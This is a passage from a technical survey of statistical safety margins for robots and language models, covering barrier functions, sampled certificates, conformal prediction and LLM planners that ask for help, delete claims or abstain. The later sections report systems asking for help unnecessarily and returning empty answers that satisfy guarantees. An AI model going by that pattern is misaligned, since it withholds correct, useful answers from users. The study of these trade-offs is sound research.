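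The designers assumed that the risk could rise by 0.05 points per step as the disturbance changed, which alone would use up the 5-point allowance in 100 steps, or 20 seconds. The count begins at the start of the test because nobody knows when during the test the risk was low. The coarsest version also assumed the worst about the robot's surroundings, so driving about 4 m could use up the whole allowance. That version spent nearly all its time at the full margin.

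Better knowledge of the geometry reduced the margin considerably. One version calculated how the distance to the nearest obstacle had changed, which brought the average margin down to 62%. The tightest version also used the fact that a push matters only if it points towards an obstacle, which brought the average down to 52%. Even the strongest push exceeds a half-size margin in only a third of all directions, so a change in the disturbance counts only a third as much for that candidate margin. Every version of the controller had access to the obstacle shapes, the maximum push and the fact that pushes were equally likely in every direction. A robot on an uneven floor or in wind would have to establish such facts itself.

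Lowering α to 20% doubles the allowance to 10 points but makes the test harder to pass. This helped the coarsest version, whose average margin fell from 97% to 82%, and hurt the tightest, whose margin rose from 52% to 61%.

Trakas and colleagues then made the disturbance change ten times as fast, using α = 20% and the version that tracked obstacle distance. The average margin rose from 62% to practically 100%, because the 10 points now lasted only 20 steps and the first test needed at least 18 steps to pass. Later tests could not pass in time, since all the tests shared the 20% chance of false certification, which raised the thresholds for later ones.

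When the team kept this faster disturbance but left out the bound on rising risk, the average margin fell to 66%. The risk exceeded 30% at some point in 12% of runs, still below the 20% of runs that the guarantee permits. In this maze, most of the full margin covered increases in risk that the designers could not rule out but that seldom mattered. Without the bound, however, the 20% limit is not proven to hold, and a different disturbance could have produced a worse result.

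### More caution near the boundary

A margin can also vary with the robot's distance from the limit. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea for systems whose commands are disturbed, such as a truck whose brakes deliver more or less force than commanded. Under the basic theory, input-to-state safety, a disturbance may push the system slightly past the boundary, but only by a limited amount. Its continuous-time condition restricts how fast h may fall, and a margin m tightens the restriction. A larger m reduces the possible overshoot but also pushes the system away from the boundary even where it was in no danger.

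Their two-variable example, with a disturbance of strength up to 3, shows the trade-off. Without a disturbance, the system settles at a score of 1 if there is no margin and at 1 + m if there is a constant margin m. In the tunable version, the margin shrinks as the score rises. In the last row, the margin is 10 at the boundary and falls by 18% for each unit increase in the score.

| Margin | Resting score without a disturbance | Proved limit on overshoot |
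|---|---|---|
| Constant, 1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Constant, 10 | 11 | 0.225 |
| 10 at the boundary, then falling | 4.8 | 0.216 |

The tunable margin gives about the same protection as the constant margin of 10 but lets the system rest at less than half the distance. Part of this advantage comes from choosing a constant that is larger than necessary. The overshoot limits follow from a general theorem and are loose here. A direct calculation shows that a constant margin of 2 would prevent any overshoot in this example, with a resting score of 3. If that margin also fell by 18% per unit, the score would be 2.3. Varying the margin therefore still helps, but by much less than in the table.

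Actuators limit how large a margin can be. Li, Chen and Dimarogonas (2026), in *Tunable Input-to-State Safety with Input Constraints*, took the same example and restricted commands to at most 15 in either direction. Their most cautious setting, with a margin of about 55 at the boundary, required commands beyond that limit. They proved that a permitted command exists exactly when the margin is no larger than the amount by which the actuators, at full effort, can exceed the basic condition without a margin. A car that needs nearly all its braking force to satisfy the basic condition therefore has room for almost no margin. If it cannot satisfy even the basic condition, no choice of margin helps.

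Li and colleagues applied this rule to a simulated car following another that brakes from 15 m/s to a stop. The follower could brake at up to 6 m/s² and accelerate at up to 0.8 m/s². Hand-picked settings from the earlier work produced commands outside these limits. Clipping the commands to the limits made the car accelerate slowly and stay much further back. The calculated setting had a margin about 11 times smaller at the boundary. With it, the car stayed within the limits and followed most closely, without a collision.

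The example does not fully prove that every safe state has a permitted command. The proof requires every safe state to lie within 0.1 of a test point. Li and colleagues used 2,000 points, but covering the stated range of distances and speeds that densely would take millions. They also assumed that h changes by at most 0.2 per unit of change in the state, although it rises by 1 for every extra metre of distance. With a finer grid and the correct slope, the required margin could be smaller than the one they calculated.

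### Certifying recovery instead of confinement

All these filters try to keep the robot permanently inside a safe set while it runs its ordinary controller, a property called forward invariance. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong property to certify for robots that work near their limits. Proving it requires a model that is accurate at the edge of the safe set, where tyres slide and data are scarce. Filters also keep changing the robot's commands near that edge, where it often performs best.

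One proposal is to certify a separate recovery controller and calculate a tube of states around its path from which it is certain to bring the robot back. The ordinary controller, which may be learned or experimental, runs unaltered while the robot is inside the tube. A monitor switches to the recovery controller before the robot leaves the tube.

An error margin is still necessary, but the recovery controller now has to provide it. Suppose the controller pulls the robot towards the path at a speed of k times its distance from the path, and the tube has radius r. The inward speed at the tube's edge is then kr, so the robot stays in the tube if disturbances and model error together push it outwards at no more than kr. A larger error requires a stronger recovery controller or a wider tube, and the whole tube must fit inside the safe set.

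The ordinary controller must also stay in the tube until the switch. Berrueta and colleagues' monitor rechecks the measured state regularly, so it does not depend on a correct long-range forecast. But the proof needs a limit on how quickly the ordinary controller can carry the robot towards the edge between two checks, so their description of that controller as free of any modelling requirement is too strong. If nobody knows that limit, the monitor must switch early, much as the e-value filter returns to its full margin when nobody can bound the risk.

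For one two-variable model, Berrueta and colleagues calculated the true safe set exactly and compared it with their tube, the certified envelope. The tube covered 82.9% of the safe set's area and left out the other 17.1% because it was conservative. Researchers can rarely measure this loss so directly. The model was a favourable case, because its controls could steer both variables independently and a change of coordinates made its motion simple. If a quadrotor with 12 variables lost the same proportion per variable, its tube would cover only about a third of the true safe set.

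On the same model, the tube was 31.7% larger than the set approved by a backup filter, which simulates a fallback controller for a fixed time and checks that it reaches safety. That difference depends on the simulation time of 1.25 time units. At 2.29 units the two areas were equal, and the formula in the paper implies that a long enough simulation would approve 94% of the true safe set. The tube's advantage is that checking it takes a single calculation instead of a simulation at every step.

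In 20 simulated quadrotor flights past an obstacle of uncertain size, the recovery method reached the goal in 5.2 seconds on average and the backup filter in 6.7. Neither hit the obstacle, but the recovery method passed closer to it, with a minimum clearance of 0.15 m instead of 0.23 m. An ordinary barrier filter collided in all 20 flights. This is weak evidence against such filters, because the team had set it to avoid a ball of radius 0.30 m when the actual obstacles measured at least 0.66 m from centre to surface.

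The time saving is also poor evidence that running an aggressive controller helps. No flight left the tube, so the quadrotor was always within 8 cm of its scheduled position on the recovery path. The fast plan can therefore have saved little time compared with following the recovery path from the start. Most of the saving probably came from the path itself and from avoiding the backup filter's constant adjustments.

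The team also tested the method on a full-size autonomous racing car, in rain, at up to 20 m/s. The tube allowed the car to move up to 1.41 m to the side of its conservative line. In 30 minutes, the monitor switched to the recovery controller eight times, and each time the car returned close to that line. In the one recovery that the paper describes in detail, the monitor scheduled the switch 0.93 seconds before the car was predicted to cross the limit, so the car again left some of the permitted range unused. The proof covers a single switch to the recovery controller, with no switch back. The car must have switched back to its aggressive controller between the eight recoveries, and Berrueta and colleagues leave certifying that step to future work.

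## What higher statistical confidence costs in sampled and conformal guarantees

For many systems, nobody can prove a worst-case limit on the error. Engineers can instead run the system many times, count the failures and estimate how often it will fail in future, though there is a small chance that the sample was unrepresentative.

### Certifying a region by sampling it

*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, which Lin and Bansal published in December 2023, gives the calculation for a neural network that scores states by how safe they are. An engineer chooses a cutoff, provisionally treats every state with a higher score as safe, and then tests that region:

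1. Draw N random starting states from the region.
2. Simulate the controller from each state and count the failures, k.
3. Choose β, the acceptable chance that the sample is misleading, and find the smallest ε for which

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed over i = 0, 1, …, k.

The left side is the chance of k or fewer failures in N runs if a fraction ε of the region is unsafe. When that chance is at most β, the engineer can state with confidence 1 − β that the unsafe fraction is no larger than ε.

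If no run fails, the condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β, so N must be at least about ln(1/β)/ε.

| Permitted unsafe fraction ε | Runs needed, β = 0.05 | β = 10⁻⁶ | β = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 1,375 | 3,666 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 13,809 | 36,823 |
| 0.00001 | 299,572 | 1,381,545 | 3,684,118 |

Higher confidence requires relatively few extra runs. Moving from β = 0.05 to 10⁻¹⁶ multiplies the number of runs by only 12, while dividing ε by 100 multiplies it by 100. With β = 10⁻¹⁶, an engineer could try a million cutoffs and still have at most a 1 in 10 billion chance of issuing any false certificate.

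For their earlier certificates, Lin and Bansal drew 75,683 states to reach ε = 0.001, about twice as many as the table requires. Their number fits a simpler but loose bound, 2(ln(1/β) + 1)/ε.

### Tolerating a few failures

That earlier method allowed no failures in the final batch. The newer theorem allows them (k > 0) and requires only slightly more runs for each one. For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, one failure raises the required number of runs from 36,823 to about 40,500.

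In the problem with three cars that must avoid one another, allowing no failures produced a certificate of 99.999% safety over a volume of 0.56. Accepting 99.974% safety raised the certified volume by 45%, to 0.81, but also raised the permitted unsafe fraction from 1 to 26 per 100,000.

Almost everything the stricter certificate excluded was safe. If the samples are spread evenly over the region, unsafe states take up at most 0.00026 × 0.81, or about 0.0002, of the volume. Even if all of them lay in the added volume of 0.25, they would make up less than 0.1% of it.

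Higher confidence raises the upper bound on the estimated risk. In one region of the three-car problem, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, a rate of 0.0198%. The theorem bounds the unsafe fraction at 0.021% with 90% confidence, and at about 0.0265% with β = 10⁻¹⁶.

More simulations bring the bound closer to the true failure rate, but they can't correct a network that scores states badly. Lin and Bansal therefore retrained the network on simulated outcomes and penalised overestimates of safety 1,000 times as heavily as underestimates. At 99.99% assured safety, retraining increased the certified volume for the three cars only from 0.782 to 0.800. For a simulated rocket landing, it rose from 0.334 to 0.366. When they added no-go zones beside the landing pad, the original network had no certified volume at this level, while the retrained one had 0.19.

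These certificates cover only the learned safety controller, but a robot usually runs an ordinary controller and switches to the safety controller when necessary. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) applies the same theorem to the combined system by counting failures over complete runs. In a simulated highway overtaking task, the paper's combination of five learned filters failed in 2 of 50 runs. By the binomial bound, this result establishes with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 12%.

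### How conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin

An engineer can use sampling to check whether a given cutoff is good enough. In split conformal prediction, the engineer instead chooses the miscoverage level α and calculates the margin from past errors. The method is called "split" because these calibration errors come from data kept separate from the model's training data.

Suppose a model predicts where a robot will be, and n test runs give n prediction errors. The next run will produce one more. If the n + 1 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to take any rank from smallest to largest. Ignoring ties, the chance that it is among the m smallest is m/(n + 1). For this to be at least 1 − α, the engineer needs

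m = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The margin is the m-th smallest calibration error. With 100 errors and α = 0.05, m is 96, and the chance that the new error stays within the margin is 96/101, or just over 95%.

The argument does not depend on the model's accuracy or the shape of the error distribution, so it works for anything with a measurable error, including text. A poor model gets a wide margin. However, if m is larger than n, no finite margin is valid, so the engineer needs at least 1/α − 1 cases, which is 19 for 95% coverage and 999 for 99.9%.

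Exchangeability holds when all the cases are independent draws from the same conditions. It fails if the calibration runs were on dry roads and the new run is on ice. Successive moments of a single run can also violate it, because their errors tend to be similar.

Lin and Bansal proved that split conformal prediction is a special case of certification by sampling. For their safety certificates, the two methods give the same bound.

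### What 90% coverage means

The guarantee is an average over the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. With 100 errors and α = 0.1, the margin is the 91st smallest error. The actual coverage then averages 90.1%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across calibration sets, and is below 90% for 45% of them.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses a stricter rule for teams of robots that also limits the chance of drawing a misleading calibration set. To be 95% sure that the actual coverage is at least 90%, an engineer with 100 errors has to set the margin at the 96th smallest. If the errors are normally distributed, this typically widens the margin from about 1.65 to 1.96 standard deviations. With 10,000 errors, the standard deviation of the coverage is only 0.3 percentage points, so the same assurance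 requires a smaller increase in the margin.

The guarantee also holds only on average across situations. Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, simulated a robot on normal ground and on slippery ground, where it slid 30% further than its model predicted. A single margin with a 90% target covered 100% of test cases on normal ground but only 62% to 72% on slippery ground. Such a margin can still meet its target if, for example, a third of all cases are slippery and it covers 70% of them, since the average coverage is then 90%.

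On normal ground, the prediction regions had 40 to 53 times the volume of the smallest comparable regions with 90% coverage. The regions had four dimensions, two for position and two for velocity, so they were about 2.5 to 2.7 times as wide as needed in each. On slippery ground, the same margin gave too little protection.

### The price of covering a whole path

A 95% guarantee for each step of a journey does not give a 95% guarantee for the whole journey. The simplest remedy uses the union bound, under which the chance of at least one failure is at most the sum of the chances at each step. To keep the total at or below 5% over 20 steps, an engineer can allow each step a 0.05/20, or 0.25%, chance of failure.

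Each step now needs at least 1/0.0025 − 1 = 399 calibration cases instead of 19. The margin must also cover more of the tail of the error distribution, so for one-dimensional normal errors it grows from 1.96 to 3.02 standard deviations. With 200 steps, the figures would be 3,999 cases and 3.66 standard deviations.

Suppose the sensor in the braking example has normal errors with a standard deviation of 5 m. A margin that covers one reading is 9.8 m, which gives a speed limit of 24.5 m/s. A margin that covers 20 readings is 15.1 m, which lowers the limit to 23.2 m/s. The margin grows only modestly because large errors are very rare in a normal distribution, and it would have to grow more if they were more common.

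The union bound is almost exact when the errors at different steps are independent. In that case, the ideal margin for 20 steps is also 3.02 standard deviations to two decimal places. But if the same error persists for the entire path, 1.96 standard deviations are enough, and the rest of the margin is unnecessary. Real paths usually lie between these extremes, since a robot that is off course at one step is likely to be off course at the next.

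An engineer can avoid the union bound by giving each path one score, its largest error at any step. Conformal prediction then treats the path as a single case, so 95% coverage needs 19 paths instead of 399, and the margin reflects any correlation between steps. But this method applies the same margin at every step, even at the start, where the robot has had no time to drift.

### Planning with tighter constraints

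*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (Natraj, Sinopoli and Kantaros, 2026) uses whole-path scores to plan with an inaccurate model. The method enlarges every obstacle by the conformal margin and shrinks the goal by the same amount. Any path that solves this harder problem in the model also solves the original problem on the real robot, with the chosen probability.

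The simulated goals were circles with a radius of 5 units. A margin of 1 unit removes 36% of a goal's area, a margin of 2 units removes 64%, and a margin above 5 units removes the entire goal.

For a quadrotor with random disturbances, about 80% of executed plans reached the goal without a collision when the target was 30%, and 100% did when the target was 90%. Without a margin, about 55% of plans succeeded on the same problems. Success rates were well above the lower targets because a robot can drift further than the margin without hitting anything. An engineer who needs 80% success and sets the target at 80% would therefore give up more space than necessary.

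These rates count only the problems where the planner found a path. As the target rose, the planner found paths for fewer problems, a decline that Natraj and colleagues show only in a plot. The unsolved problems include those lost to the margin, but the planner might have solved some of them with more time.

The score combines errors in position, angle and speed, although the obstacles restrict only position, so errors in speed can enlarge the obstacles needlessly. The score should also use the worst error over every control sequence that solves the problem in the model. Natraj and colleagues tried ten sequences per problem, so they may have missed the worst error and made the margin too small for the formal guarantee.

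In *Safe-Ballbot*, Vu and Nguyen (2026) simulated a robot that balances on a ball and similarly enlarged moving obstacles to allow for errors in predicting their motion. This eliminated collisions in 30 random crossing scenarios and reduced them in an endless run. After 30 runs without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

### One margin for everything, or several

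One improvement is to calibrate different situations separately, as Lin and Bansal did with their ten groups of states. Marques and Berenson's method uses a decision tree to group cases with similar errors, based on the robot's speed, its command and a camera image of the ground ahead. It then uses separate calibration data to set a margin for each group. The table gives the range over four maps, with volumes relative to the smallest comparable region with 90% coverage.

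| Margin | Coverage, normal ground | Coverage, slippery ground | Volume, normal ground | Volume, slippery ground | Runs that reached every goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own 90% region | 90% | 6% | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0–33% |
| One global margin | 100% | 62–72% | 40–53 | 0.7–0.9 | 0% |
| Local, by speed and command | 100% | 89–91% | 58–61 | 1.0 | 100% |
| Local, with camera images as well | 91% | 91–94% | 1.0–1.05 | 1.11–1.15 | 100% |

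The global margin made the robot less safe. The robot's planner penalised predicted collisions but did not forbid them. The margin was so wide that every candidate plan appeared to end in a collision, and the penalty no longer distinguished good plans from bad ones. The robot headed straight for its goal and never completed a run safely.

The margin's width alone does not explain this failure. The margins based on speed and command were even wider on normal ground, yet the robot always succeeded with them, taking 2% to 7% longer than with camera images. They probably worked because, unlike a global margin, they shrink when the robot slows down, so the planner could find an acceptable plan by driving more slowly.

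The method that uses camera images needed no calibration data from its test map. Its formal guarantee covers only one step, so its success over whole runs is an experimental result. The simulation also assumed that the robot recognised obstacles perfectly.

Smaller groups also leave less data for each margin. Marques and Berenson required at least 300 cases per group when they built the tree, which leaves about 130 per group for calibration. That is ample for 90% coverage, but 99.9% coverage would require at least 999 calibration cases in every group. No finite amount of data can guarantee a chosen level of coverage in each individual situation, unless the margin is uselessly wide.

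A neural network can also choose the margin. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) trained a network to set the clearance at each point of a path from 20 features, such as the width of the passage, then used separate data to add a conformal correction. In simulation, the robot faced hidden obstacles, errors in its own position and glass that its laser scanner missed.

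| Map | Success: no margin | Global | Learned | Path length: no margin | Global | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office 1 | 81.6% | 89.2% | 92.8% | 21.9 m | 24.8 m | 22.8 m |
| Office 2 | 77.2% | 87.6% | 91.2% | 48.4 m | 51.3 m | 49.2 m |
| Shopping mall | 75.6% | 86.8% | 90.4% | 62.5 m | 68.2 m | 64.9 m |
| Room | 83.3% | 90.4% | 93.6% | 20.1 m | 22.2 m | 20.9 m |
| Narrow passages | 72.0% | 85.2% | 89.6% | 31.4 m | 36.1 m | 33.7 m |

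On average, the learned margins succeeded in 91.5% of runs and the global margin in 87.8%, even though the global margin kept the robot further from obstacles, with an average minimum clearance of 0.36 m compared with 0.30 m. The global margin also lengthened paths by 6% to 15%, compared with 2% to 7% for the learned margins. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference in success to where the robot had more clearance. The learned margins let it pass close to obstacles in wide passages but kept it further away at doorways and corners.

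Kumar and colleagues also used learned margins to show how far the true edges of an object might lie from the box that a vision system draws around it. These margins were 46% to 54% narrower than standard ones at roughly 90% coverage. Part of this reduction came from setting a lower coverage target for large objects, which have the widest margins. Coverage was 94.2% for small objects and 84.7% for large ones.

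### Working safely beyond the provable set

If a certificate is conservative, a controller should often work outside the states it covers. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) tested this with a simulated car in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*. They calculated a chain of sets of states around a planned path. From every state in one set, some permitted command is certain to bring the car into the next, despite any disturbance within a stated limit. They then trained neural networks to steer the car through the chain.

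All 1,000 runs from random states in the first set reached the target without entering a forbidden area. Xu and colleagues then enlarged that set by 10%, 20% and 30% in every direction and ran 1,000 tests for each size, all of which also succeeded. The set has three dimensions, so after the 30% enlargement about 54% of its volume lay outside the original. In another test, an earlier controller that solves an optimization problem at each step found no command that would take the car from a state outside the first set into the second, but the neural controller reached the target from the same state.

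The size of the enlargement does not directly measure how conservative the proof is, because the calculated sets protect against the worst possible disturbance at every step, while the tests used random disturbances. Some of the additional starting states might fail under a worst-case disturbance. The neural controller also has no worst-case proof of its own, even inside the original set.

Xu and colleagues report a 99.9% guarantee for the next run. This figure is 1,000/1,001, the conformal average over possible samples. If an engineer also wants 95% confidence that the sample was not misleading, 1,000 runs without a failure support a success rate of at least 99.7%. If the allowed probability of a misleading sample is 10⁻¹⁶, the β that Lin and Bansal use, the same runs support only 96.4%.

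### When conditions change

All these guarantees depend on future cases resembling the calibration cases. A change in the mix of situations alone can break a global guarantee. For example, the margin that covers 100% of cases on normal ground and 70% on slippery ground covers 90% on average when one third of cases are slippery, but only 80% when two thirds are. Separate margins for the two surfaces would keep their coverage when the mix changes.

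Separate margins do not help with a surface that is missing from the calibration data. In the first row of Marques and Berenson's results, the model's own margin was correct for normal ground, where it covered 90% of cases, but it covered only 6% on slippery ground. Calibration data cannot reveal such a failure in advance, so the robot has to collect new data, for example with the online tests that Trakas and colleagues use.

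Sampled certificates have the same weakness because their failure rate depends on where the starting states come from. Suppose 0.026% of a certified region is unsafe and all the unsafe states lie in one hundredth of its volume. A robot that always starts in that part would fail in up to 2.6% of runs, 100 times the certified rate.

The margin can also change the conditions a system operates in. In the highway simulation, Tabbara and colleagues subtracted a conformal margin from each network's safety score, so a wider margin made the car switch to its safety controller earlier. Of the five networks, the one with the widest margin failed most often, in 22% of 50 runs, and the one with the narrowest failed least often, in 2%. Without any safety filter, the failure rate was 46%. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that early switching activated the safety controller far from danger, in states that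 were rare in its training. Network quality is another possible explanation. The margin measures how much a network overestimates safety, so a poor network gets a wide margin and may also have learned a poor safety controller.

Cherenson and Panagou account for this feedback by adding an allowance to the margin. If changing the margin can increase a robot's error by at most M, adding M to the old conformal margin preserves the guarantee. Suppose that robots currently use a margin of 1.0 m, that their recorded errors require a margin of 1.4 m, and that each metre of change in the margin can add up to half a metre of error. The new margin r must then satisfy r = 1.4 + 0.5(r − 1.0), which gives 1.8 m. If each metre of change could add a full metre of error, no finite margin would satisfy the equation, and the robots would need a controller less sensitive to its own margin.

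## How conformal guarantees make language models say less or ask for help

A conformal margin for a robot's position is a distance that can be enlarged to meet a stricter guarantee, but text has no such distance, so a language model system has to change its output. It may keep several candidate answers instead of one, delete doubtful claims, decline to answer or ask a person for help.

### A robot planner that asks

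Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, a planner for robots that follow written instructions. In their example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but the counter holds both a plastic bowl and a metal one. The planner works in four steps:

1. A language model writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E for anything not on the list.
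2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which action is correct. The probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.
3. The planner keeps every option that scores at or above a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose, and the person stops the robot if none of them is right.

Suppose the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30. With a threshold of 0.4, only the plastic bowl remains an option, so the robot heats it without asking. If the threshold drops to 0.2, both bowls remain and the robot asks which one the person meant. A higher confidence level lowers the threshold, so more options remain and the robot asks more often.

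Ren and colleagues set the threshold using 400 scenarios in which they knew the correct action. For 85% confidence, the basic conformal rule would use the 60th lowest score that the model gave to a correct action. They also wanted to be 99% sure that their calibration set was not misleading, so they lowered the threshold to the 44th lowest score, and the planner in effect aims for 89%. For tasks with several steps, they score a whole plan by its lowest-scoring step, which avoids the union bound.

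| Test on real robots | Confidence level | Average set size | Help rate | Correct plans | Correct plans without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, several steps | 75% | 1.72 | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 76% | 41% |
| Kitchen tasks, one step | 85% | 2.22 | 67% | 87% | 62% |

In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of its tasks, because the guarantee covers the choice of action and the robot can still fail to carry it out. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the model receives an accurate description of the scene.

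Many of the questions were unnecessary in hindsight. On its own, the model's first choice was wrong in 38% of kitchen tasks, but the robot asked for help in 67%. If the two sets of runs were comparable, it asked in at least 29% of tasks even though its first choice was right. Some of those questions were still sensible, since a correct guess about an ambiguous instruction may be luck.

A weaker model has to ask for help more often to meet the same guarantee. GPT-3.5 tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content. In a test without the physical robot, 87% of its plans were still correct, but its help rate was 86%.

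### Training a planner to ask less

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reduced how often a model asks for help by fine-tuning it, or training it further on examples of its task. In the paper's simulation, a robot moves objects around a grid by choosing among six actions, such as turning left or picking something up. Before fine-tuning, the small model was often confident in the wrong action. To meet a 95% guarantee, it therefore had to keep all six actions as options and ask for help at every step.

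Ordinary fine-tuning raises the score of the correct action. Wang and colleagues added a penalty that applies when the set contains both the correct action and its strongest rival. The penalty is close to zero when the correct action is missing, so the model learns to include the correct action before it learns to exclude the rival. Because the scores change during training, they regularly recalculated the threshold.

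| Confidence level | Set size: ordinary | Set size: with penalty | Help rate: ordinary | Help rate: with penalty | Missions without a question: ordinary | Missions without a question: with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.037 | 1.010 | 3.7% | 1.0% | 76% | 92% |
| 90% | 1.077 | 1.046 | 7.2% | 4.4% | 60% | 70% |
| 95% | 1.138 | 1.109 | 12.7% | 9.7% | 41% | 50% |
| 96% | 1.159 | 1.154 | 14.4% | 13.3% | 38% | 38% |

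Most of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning, which cut the help rate at 95% confidence from 100% to 12.7%. The penalty helped most at the loosest level and made little difference at the strictest.

The margin was also wider than necessary. At the 85% target, the model trained with the penalty succeeded in 97% of missions and asked a question in 8%. At least 89% of missions would therefore have succeeded without help, which already exceeds the target.

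These missions name a particular object, so most of the model's questions probably reflect its own weakness. Ren and colleagues, by contrast, made their instructions ambiguous on purpose. In one test, a person asks the robot to put a block next to a bowl and wants it on a particular side but doesn't say which, and the robot could not learn that preference from any amount of general training.

### Deleting claims until the rest are reliable

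A long answer may contain many correct claims and one false one. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed a method that splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one and deletes as doubtful any that score below a threshold. To set the threshold, they labelled the claims in a set of past answers as true or false and found, for each answer, the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. The conformal formula then combines these into a single threshold for new answers.

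The result, called conformal factuality, is a guarantee that, with a chosen probability, everything left in a new answer is correct. A 90% target means that at least nine in ten answers should contain no error, not that nine in ten claims are right.

Filtering out one false claim can also remove several true ones. Suppose an answer has five claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and only the third is false. The threshold has to be above 0.6 to remove the false claim, which also removes the two true claims with lower scores.

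In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests on GPT-4, the best method scored each claim by generating five more answers to the same question and counting how many contained it. Fewer than a third of the model's short biographies were free of errors, and raising that share to 80% meant deleting about half of the claims. On questions that people had typed into Google, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the error-free share by about 15 percentage points. One biography of a Canadian journalist kept the description of his career but lost his date and place of birth and his award nominations.

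Agreement among a model's own answers is weaker evidence than a reliable outside source, because the model can repeat a common misconception in every sample, as *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) tested stricter targets on systems that search for documents in several rounds before answering. They used two models and three sets of 60 questions. The ranges below cover all six combinations of model and question set.

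| Target | Claims kept | Answers with any claim left | Fully supported, among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 45–83% | 65–93% | 70–81% |
| 85% | 30–69% | 46–85% | 74–86% |
| 90% | 20–60% | 32–78% | 74–90% |
| 92.5% | 12–50% | 21–70% | 73–92% |
| 95% | 4–31% | 10–51% | 72–95% |

The small calibration sets probably made the loss at 95% worse. Each contained only 30 questions, so the conformal formula set the 95% threshold at the single worst one. A larger set would make the threshold less dependent on one bad answer. The scoring was also crude, because it measured how closely a claim and a question resembled the retrieved documents, and a false claim on the right topic can score well. Both models are small or old by current standards, and a more accurate model would have fewer false claims to remove.

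### When the guaranteed answer is empty

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it satisfies the guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledged that a strict threshold could leave answers uninformative or empty. In Rehman and Yeh's results for one set of questions with a 95% target, 97.2% of GPT-4o-mini's answers contained no unsupported claims, but most of those were empty. Of every 100 answers, about 89 were empty, 8 were fully supported and 3 contained an unsupported claim. Before filtering, at least 55 in 100 had been fully supported.

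A stricter target may not improve the answers that remain. On another set of questions, when the target rose from 80% to 95%, the share of GPT-4o-mini's non-empty answers that were fully supported rose only from 70% to 72%, while the share of answers that were non-empty fell from 65% to 10%. Almost all of the apparent gain in reliability came from returning more empty answers.

The usual reply to this objection is that researchers should report usefulness alongside reliability. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, proposed several measures of usefulness. One is the share of answers with at least one claim left, which catches empty answers but misses trivial ones, such as a biography reduced to the statement that its subject was a writer. Another therefore checks whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to answer the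 question. At strict reliability levels, every scoring method they compared on biographies kept few of the true claims.

These measures show when a guarantee is empty, but silence still counts as success under the guarantee. Fixing this requires applying the guarantee only to the answers the system gives.

### Abstaining from whole questions

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) recommends reporting two separate figures for a system that can decline to answer: its coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, and its error rate on those answers. A single score can hide that a system makes few errors because it rarely answers.

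*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) limits the error rate among the answers a system gives. The system generates ten answers to each question, measures how much they differ in meaning, and responds only if the difference is below a threshold. For each possible threshold, Dong and Shinnou count the errors among the calibration questions that the system would answer, and bound the true error rate with the same binomial formula that Lin and Bansal use. They choose the threshold that answers the most questions while keeping this bound within the permitted error rate. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the target is unattainable, so abstaining on every question does not count as meeting it.

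The table gives their results on multiple-choice questions that test common sense.

| Permitted error | Qwen2.5-14B: error | Qwen2.5-14B: answered | Llama-3.1-8B: error | Llama-3.1-8B: answered | Vicuna-13B: error | Vicuna-13B: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 16.8% | 100% | 27.1% | 100% | 34.7% | 100% |
| 20% | 16.8% | 100% | 19.0% | 87.4% | 18.5% | 64.6% |
| 15% | 14.1% | 95.9% | 14.0% | 77.0% | 13.5% | 46.8% |
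| 10% | 9.2% | 86.5% | 9.0% | 60.8% | 7.1% | 13.2% |
| 5% | 4.4% | 66.1% | 4.1% | 39.1% | 5.5% | 4.1% |

Each time the error limit is tightened, the model withholds more correct answers for every wrong one it avoids. For every 100 questions, the 10% limit spares Qwen2.5-14B's users about 9 wrong answers and withholds about 5 correct ones. Tightening the limit from 10% to 5% avoids another 5 wrong answers but withholds another 15 correct ones.

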